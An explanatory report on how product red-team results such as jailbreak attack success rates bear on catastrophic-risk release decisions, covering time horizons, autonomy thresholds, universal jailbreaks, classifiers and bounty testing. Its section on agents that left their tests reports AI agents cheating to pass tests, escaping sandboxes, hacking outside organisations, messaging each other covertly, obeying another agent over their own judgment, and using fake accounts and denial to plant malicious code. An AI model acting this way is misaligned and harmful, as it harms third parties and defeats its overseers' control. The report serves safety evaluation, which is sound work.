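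A customer who wants a reliable assistant should look at the figure for 80% or 99% success. For replication, a 10% success rate may be enough, because a copy needs to escape only once.

The 27-hour figure is rough. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that human completion times are very uncertain, and that correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though anything from no reduction to 60% is possible. That analysis, from March, used an older set of tasks, but if the same 30% cut applied here, 27 hours would become 19.

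Equal multiples of the time horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person two minutes were nearly as hard for the models as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

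Models also do worse where no program can check the answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A long time horizon makes replication more plausible, because long tasks and replication both require a model to stick to a plan and recover from mistakes. But software tasks don't usually include a security team trying to stop the model. A time horizon also measures only whether a model can do a task, not whether it would try to replicate unasked, since METR tells the model to do the task.

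### Microsoft's autonomy levels

Microsoft also uses human working time in its thresholds for advanced autonomy:

| Level | What the model can do on its own |
|---|---|
| Low | A few basic tasks, including software tasks that take a person less than an hour |
| Medium | More complex tasks, including software tasks worth a few hours of human work, but a person has to step in when errors get complicated or the environment changes |
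| High | A range of generalist tasks worth several days of human work, while correcting complex errors; or the vast majority of coding tasks at the level of human experts |
| Critical | The whole of AI research and development, at a fraction of the cost of human labour, speeding it up greatly |

METR's figure of 27 hours doesn't by itself put the best public models at Microsoft's "high" level, even though it is more than three eight-hour working days. The figure is for a 50% success rate, mostly in software, while Microsoft gives no success rate and asks for generalist work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

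A model can also reach "high" through coding alone. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks, so a Microsoft model as good as the best public ones would probably rate "high" even if it wrote poor reports. An evaluator could still argue that the vast majority of coding tasks includes many with no checkable answer, and Microsoft's wording doesn't settle this.

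"Critical" looks further off, because a model that can't design a useful evaluation can't run the whole research process. But full automation and major acceleration may not arrive together. Newsroom America mentions another, heavily redacted METR study that suggested AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. That could count as a major acceleration even though people still do part of the work.

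If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the best models will go from handling one hour of work to handling three working days of it in about 17 months. Microsoft reviews its framework at least once a year, so the best models could easily be one or two levels higher at each review than at the last.

Microsoft has not yet set levels for loss of control, and the autonomy levels can't replace them. A model that does a week's work exactly as instructed would rate "high" for autonomy, while a weaker model that ignores instructions to stop might rate only "medium".

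### Agents that left their tests

Loss of control is no longer confined to laboratory tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an incident during the company's internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026. OpenAI had given agents practice problems in breaking into software and meant to keep them off the internet. The agents, most of them running a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, got online anyway. Over the next few days, they broke into systems at the model-hosting company Hugging Face and took control of part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI says the events didn't affect its customers' data.

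The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and 93% of the problems the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. When they couldn't find a proper solution, they looked for answers elsewhere. Most already had the right answer by cheating, but their written reasoning shows they expected the grading program to check how they had got it. OpenAI's version didn't check, so breaking into another company didn't raise their scores.

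OpenAI had intended many of these agents to work alone, but they found a way to leave messages for one another and began to share discoveries and divide up the work. One agent reasoned that it shouldn't harm real systems, then went ahead after another agent told it to. Others called the activity unethical and refused to join. Testing one agent at a time would have missed much of this, because an agent's behavior depended partly on the other agents it interacted with.

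The agents had some of the abilities that replication requires. They gained control of other people's computers, and they restored their own internet access and messages after OpenAI rebuilt the system they were using. OpenAI's account doesn't describe any agent copying its weights to another machine, so this was a loss of control without replication.

OpenAI discovered this only after an alert on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had made the break-in public. A team had seen some of the behaviour in May, but the people who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't learn of its significance.

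On July 31, ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reported a similar disclosure from Anthropic. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reported that AISI found a case of its own after noticing unusual data leaving its systems on July 28. In 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

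In the worst incident described in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026), an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake accounts based on real people and used them to lobby one of the project's maintainers. When a bystander pointed out that the code was malicious, the agent denied it. OpenAI disclosed two more incidents on the same day, including a break-in at a real website.

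### How much the incidents prove

It seems unlikely that the Hugging Face break-in was a publicity stunt, because the victim reported it before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. AISI has no model to sell, so it has no commercial reason to stage one. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators had wondered whether the incidents were meant to show off powerful products.

The test conditions are a better reason for caution. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AISI tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. Pinsent Masons adds that AISI hadn't explicitly told the agents what they mustn't do online. Ten runs in 122 is 8% (95% confidence interval roughly 5% to 14%, if the runs were independent), but that rate applies only to this set-up. Repeating the challenge with clear rules would show how much of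 the 8% came from missing instructions.

OpenAI did something similar after its own incident, building a test of how often a model attacks the surrounding computer systems while working on the same kind of problem. With the instructions and supporting software that ChatGPT uses, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100.

Customers are better off if an agent misbehaves less often in the finished product, but the problem is then harder to find by testing the product. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 8% of runs under permissive conditions and 0.08% in the finished product. A tester who runs the product 100 times has a 92% chance of seeing no misbehavior. If customers then start 100,000 runs a day, the agent will misbehave in about 80 of them.

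The permissive conditions also occur in practice, because developers run their newest models with reduced safeguards to learn what the models can do. These agents reached the outside world during such testing. Better safeguards in the product don't protect Hugging Face from a model its developer hasn't released.

### What a product test would have recorded

A standard set of harmful prompts would have missed all of this because the agents' instructions came from legitimate testers, and no user was trying to get past a refusal. GPT-5.6 Sol's 59% refusal rate in OpenAI's jailbreak tests measures how it responds to requests for an attack, but in the OpenAI and AISI incidents it attacked outsiders without anyone asking.

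A content filter wouldn't have done much better. A message urging a volunteer to approve code may be polite. It is harmful because the sender is fake and the code is malicious, and a judge who sees only the message can't tell that.

Model M's product report has the same limitation. Suppose the maker gives Model M a browser and a set of permissions, runs it on 300 ordinary office tasks, and finds no action outside those permissions. If the runs are independent, the true rate of such actions on similar tasks is probably below 1%. This is useful evidence about Model M's tendency to exceed its permissions, but only on office tasks it can finish honestly.

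OpenAI's agents caused trouble mainly on problems they couldn't solve, so the maker should include some impossible tasks. It should run them in a closed environment where a forbidden shortcut is available, and count how often Model M takes the shortcut instead of reporting that it is stuck. The maker should also run several copies of Model M at once. To test ability, the maker should separately instruct Model M to carry out each part of replication, with its refusals removed and the best tools available.

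## How to decide what a product test can contribute to a catastrophic-risk decision

A release manager may have a product report, a trial with novices and a set of agent tests, all for the same model. To combine them, the manager should answer three questions in this order:

1. What can the model do with its refusals removed or worked around?
2. Does that ability reach the company's capability threshold?
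3. If it does, or if nobody can show that it doesn't, how well do the safeguards hold against people determined to misuse the model?

An attack success rate (ASR) on weapons prompts is evidence for the last question. The rate is easy to produce and understand, but it can't settle anything about catastrophic risk until the manager knows how much the model could help someone build a weapon. A filter that lets 2% of weapons requests through may be good enough for a model that provides no more information than an encyclopaedia, but far too weak for one that could guide a novice through a whole project.

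### Ability before safeguards

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic took the questions in this order for known chemical and biological weapons. Participants in a trial had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans. People without a model scored 25% on average, people with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and people with the stronger Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic expresses the uplift as a ratio, which was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4, both below its threshold of 2.8.

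Opus 4 fell short of that number, but Anthropic still gave the model stronger safeguards because the company couldn't rule out that it needed them. The 63% had a margin of error of 13 points, so even if the 25% were exact, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 3. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte had also judged that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in parts of the process, although it made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

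Sonnet 4 kept ordinary safeguards, such as refusal training and a ban on weapons work in the terms of use. Anthropic argues that models like Sonnet 4 add little catastrophic risk even if an attacker has full access to them. A jailbreak can hardly change that conclusion, because the people in the trial already had the model without its safeguards. If the trial was sound, a high attack success rate on weapons prompts would embarrass Anthropic but would not reveal a new danger.

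Anthropic now assumes that any model about as capable as Opus 4 needs the stronger safeguards, and saves this expensive trial for weaker models that may or may not need them. A company can safely skip testing a model for dangerous abilities if it assumes the model has them, but not if it takes a low attack success rate (ASR) as a sign that the model is harmless.

This order is for reasoning about the results, but a company can do the work in a different order. Good filters take a long time to build, so the company may have to start building them before the ability test.

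For a model that acts on its own, the last question is about monitoring and containment, and jailbreak tests contribute little to it.

### A different kind of attack success rate

Once a model is above the threshold, the attack success rate (ASR) matters a great deal, because safeguards are the main thing keeping the model's help from an attacker. But the test that measures it has to change. It should include only tasks that matter to the threat, use skilled and persistent attackers, and have experts check the answers.

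For Model M, this would mean dropping the 900 prompts in other categories. If a good history book could answer a weapons prompt, specialists would also replace it with a question about a step where novices get stuck.

The attackers' persistence matters because a weapons project takes a long time. Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It therefore worries most about "highly effective universal jailbreaks", its May 2025 safeguards report's term for jailbreaks that get detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a field. A jailbreak that works once, or that makes the model much less accurate, is less useful for such a long project.

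An ordinary attack success rate (ASR) can't show whether a jailbreak is universal. Suppose testers try 50 jailbreaks on each of 100 weapons questions. In one case, a single jailbreak works on every question and the other 49 never work. In another, each jailbreak works on two questions, and no two jailbreaks work on the same one. Both cases have 100 successes in 5,000 attempts, an ASR of 2%. If a question counts as a success when at least one jailbreak works on it, the ASR is 100% in both cases. But to get all 100 questions answered, an attacker needs only one jailbreak in the first case and 50 in the second. A more useful figure is the number of questions the best single jailbreak works on, which is 100 in the first case and two in the second.

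The experts who check the jailbroken answers need a baseline, and they can use the answers the model already gave without safeguards in the ability test. If a jailbroken answer contains nearly everything useful in the matching baseline answer, the safeguard has failed.

### Measuring safeguards in hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures safeguards by how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. The first took ten minutes to defeat using a publicly known weakness. The second took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method.

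Time is a better measure than a percentage here because the institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, so a yes-or-no result can't distinguish between them. But two systems are a small sample, and a different expert might have been quicker or slower. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours. It also warns that a model's compliance alone may not indicate risk.

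Seven hours is also only the time needed to find the jailbreak. If the finder publishes it, the next person may need only a few minutes, so a company also has to know how quickly it can fix the jailbreak. In 2025, Anthropic predicted that publicly known, highly effective universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. At that limit, an attacker would still have 18 to 36 days of access during a six-month project. By February 2026, Anthropic hadn't learned of any such jailbreak becoming public, but it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the ones that testers reported privately.

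Anthropic's argument depends partly on attackers needing help throughout a project. If someone could get a complete plan in one session and carry it out without the model, a single day of access might be enough. Anthropic thinks this is less likely but admits it isn't confident.

The expert time needed also varies by subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on the UK institute's work, gives five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The average, about two and a half hours, describes neither. A company may have concentrated its best defences on biology, in which case a product test made up mostly of other subjects could underestimate those defences. The same test might overestimate a company's defences against biological misuse if it has no special ones.

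More capable models aren't reliably harder to jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attack, and found that benchmark scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Resistance seems to depend mainly on how much work the company has put into its defences.

### Paid hackers and an automated competitor

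Anthropic's main defence against biological misuse is a set of classifiers that monitor conversations with the model and block dangerous ones. A newer version screens all traffic with a check of the model's internal activity that takes little compute, then sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Anthropic reported that attacks succeeded less often against this version than against any other approach it had tested, and that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for it. That may change, because in February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

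Anthropic also pays outsiders to attack its classifiers. It says approved hackers try to get informative answers to eight harmful biological questions, and can earn up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. On average, more than 100 have taken part each month since May 2025. This is much closer to the catastrophic threat model than Model M's test was, because the attackers are skilled, can keep trying for weeks and have a reason to look for one method that works on every question. One weakness is that software decides whether the answers are informative enough. Having biologists read a sample would show how often the software is wrong.

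In October 2026, Anthropic reported that an automated attacker had outdone the hackers. It tried the same eight questions on three generations of classifiers, beating the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and matching it in the other. The attacker needed 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests had run for weeks or months.

Defenders can use this to find weaknesses quickly before release. But it also weakens an argument Anthropic made in February, when it cited the small number of universal jailbreaks found in extensive human testing as a reason to think attackers would struggle to find their own. The testers evidently missed a good deal, although the October comparison doesn't show how many universal jailbreaks they missed, because it scored each question separately and a different attack could have succeeded on each one.

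Anthropic and the UK institute also seem to disagree about how useful jailbroken answers are. Anthropic said in February that, in limited testing, most of the jailbreaks it knew of appeared to make its models less capable. The institute says its universal jailbreaks get answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Both may be right, because Anthropic was describing all the jailbreaks people had found, while the institute's experts kept working until they had a good one. A determined attacker would do the same, so the institute's result is the safer one to plan for. It is also consistent with Zhu and colleagues' finding that the strongest Claude model they tested lost little ability when jailbroken.

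Google DeepMind considers safeguards once a model has reached a critical capability level. It signed a new research agreement with the UK AI Security Institute in December 2025. Microsoft rates a model again after adding protections. Its partnership with the institute, which began in May 2026, includes safeguard testing.

### A jailbreak that weaker models could match

A jailbreak of a dangerous model can also give an attacker almost nothing. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On June 12, after learning of their report,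 the US government imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. The jailbreak hadn't unlocked any of the abilities that made the underlying model unusually dangerous. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests.

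Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models it had compared, so others could check. A stronger objection is that five of the eight models Anthropic said could write the demonstration were its own. A company that releases increasingly capable models can make each new jailbreak look harmless by comparing it with models it has already released. The Frontier Model Forum warns about this "risk creep".

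Anthropic has proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Testers score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to obtain. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, testers stop there and score it zero, however many tasks it works on.

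Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The scale is only a draft and doesn't cover weapons, but it measures what an attacker gained from a failed refusal, which most product severity scales leave out.

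### The four combinations

With an ability result and a safeguard result for the same threat, the manager can use this table:

| Ability without refusals | Safeguards against determined misuse | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | Weak | This threat doesn't block release. Fix the harmful answers as policy failures, and test the ability again when the model or its tools improve. |
| Below the threshold | Strong | Release, but check whether the safeguards are obstructing legitimate work for little benefit. |
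| Above the threshold | Weak | Hold back general release. Strengthen the safeguards, or limit the model to vetted users under tight controls. |
| Above the threshold | Strong | General release is possible. Keep attacking the safeguards, repair them quickly, and test again after every important change. |

If evaluators can't tell whether the model is above the threshold, the manager should use the rows for a model above it. In both of those rows, the model also needs protection against theft.

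The same model can belong in different rows for different threats. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two forms of one model, judges that the model crosses one weapons threshold because it could meaningfully help somebody with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The model falls short of a separate threshold for novel weapons, though Anthropic isn't certain of this. A strong result for safeguards against known weapons doesn't automatically cover novel ones.

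Safeguards below a threshold can be too strong because they have drawbacks. As of February, Anthropic had not extended its strictest filters to all work that could contribute to novel weapons. It feared that doing so would slow useful research in the life sciences, and it wasn't sure the benefit to society would be worth it.

Anthropic has released a single model in two ways. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that strong safeguards allow the company to offer Fable 5.2 to everyone. Organisations doing suitable work in security or biomedical research can apply for vetted access to Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards.

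Developers of open-weight models have fewer options because users can remove the refusals and, as the UK AI Security Institute points out, switch off any separate filters. If the model is above a threshold, its safeguards will therefore usually count as weak. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. In October 2026, the Institute reported that this worked well for open-weight protein models, but that further training might undo it.

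### Anthropic's November pause

Three weeks after releasing Fable 5.2, Anthropic was in the situation described in the row for dangerous models with weak safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), disclosed on November 30, 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Amodei added that Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring and controls.

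Amodei's explanation refers to "more capable models", so it holds even if the classifiers haven't got worse. A filter that was good enough for Fable 5.2 could stay the same, with the same ASR, and still be inadequate for the next model because that model can provide more dangerous help. No fixed ASR can therefore serve as a pass mark for every model.

The pause also delayed some of Anthropic's product launches. Accepting that delay is better evidence that the company takes its safeguard tests seriously than a promise in a framework would be, but it isn't evidence that the earlier releases were safe.

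### Model M in two rows

Model M's safeguards are weak on the evidence so far, since six of 100 plain weapons requests succeeded on a single try.

Suppose that evaluators remove Model M's refusals and try hard to get useful help from it, but it still fails the essential tasks. Novices who use it do no better than novices with a search engine, and the trial is large enough to rule out a dangerous improvement. Specialists read the six answers and find only information that is available in a library. Model M is then below the threshold, even though its safeguards are weak. The six answers don't justify blocking the release on catastrophic grounds, but they are still policy failures that the maker should fix, because customers don't expect a shopping assistant to discuss nerve agents.

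In the other version, novices complete 40% of a harmless practice task with Model M and 10% without it, which puts the model above its maker's threshold. The six answers are identical to those in the first version, and specialists still find nothing new in them. But the answers may now block the release, because they are evidence that the model can answer weapons requests even without a jailbreak, and another such answer might give a novice the help they need.

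The maker could respond by adding a classifier for weapons questions and repeating the product test. If all 100 requests then failed, the maker would have fixed the known leak, but the model would still need a proper safeguard test. In that test, skilled attackers should spend weeks trying to get answers to questions that specialists have chosen, and the specialists should compare any answers with what Model M produces when its refusals are off.

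A product test can reveal a problem more easily than it can show that a model is safe. If a model above the threshold gives dangerous answers to plain requests, that is enough to show its safeguards are too weak, without hiring experts. The test can also give early warning of a dangerous ability if a specialist reads one of the dangerous answers and finds expert help that isn't available elsewhere. But a clean product report doesn't establish that the safeguards are strong enough or that the model lacks dangerous abilities.

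### What product testers can pass on

Many of the tools for product testing can also test safeguards against catastrophic misuse. Programs that send thousands of prompts and record the replies work just as well with specialist questions. Anthropic, for instance, regularly sends identical test prompts to its models on Amazon's and Google's cloud services and on its own platform to check that the classifiers block the same content everywhere.

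Libraries of old attacks are useful as a minimum standard. The UK institute's experts defeated the system in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness, which a product team with an up-to-date library might have caught. A model that fails against the library isn't ready for more expensive tests. Passing doesn't prove much, though, since a skilled attacker will try something new.

Product teams also know how to handle incidents. They receive reports from users, reproduce the problem, decide how urgent it is, and check that the fix hasn't broken anything else. The same steps apply to a universal jailbreak, although the deadlines have to be shorter. Product teams are also used to measuring how often a filter blocks innocent requests, which a company needs to know before making it stricter.

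Product testers' most valuable contribution may be their knowledge of where the model runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological classifiers didn't run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. In February, Anthropic had listed exemptions for up to 10,000 people at a life sciences company, for US government users with security clearance, and for a few hundred others. Hackers could have attacked the public product for a year without noticing that 50,000 people were using the models without these classifiers. Somebody with a complete list of the company's products, contractors and special arrangements would have been more likely to notice.

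Other parts of a product test don't transfer. A general-purpose judge can recognise a refusal or an insult, but can't reliably tell whether a laboratory procedure would work. Averages across categories hide the result for the one category that matters, and adding 1,000 easy prompts about insults can improve the average without making it any harder to get help with a weapon. A pass mark such as "no more than 2%" is a judgement about how many bad answers customers will tolerate. For a model above a weapons threshold, a single method that reliably gets past the safeguards can be unacceptable, however low the percentage of bad answers.

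### A checklist of common misreadings

Before using a product result in a catastrophic-risk decision, check for these mistakes:

- Reading refusals as ignorance. A low ASR may mean only that the model knows the answer and declined to give it.
- Reading a high ASR as proof of catastrophic danger. Most novices in Zhang and colleagues' study showed no sign of difficulty with the safeguards, but what they could do with the answers was a separate question.
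- Assuming that a jailbreak doesn't exist because nobody has found one. Ask who looked, for how long and with what tools. When testers had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, Anthropic still thought that somebody would probably find one eventually.
- Applying a result for one attack to all attacks. Fable 5's new classifier blocked more than 99% of attempts with the technique that Amazon reported, which is not the same as stopping 99% of attackers.
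- Using an old result for new safeguards. In August 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. An earlier test describes filters that no longer exist in that form.
- Treating "below the threshold" as a general verdict. Ask which threat, which threshold and which version of the framework.
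- Treating "released with safeguards" as a finding that the model is harmless. The company may have added the safeguards because it found the opposite.
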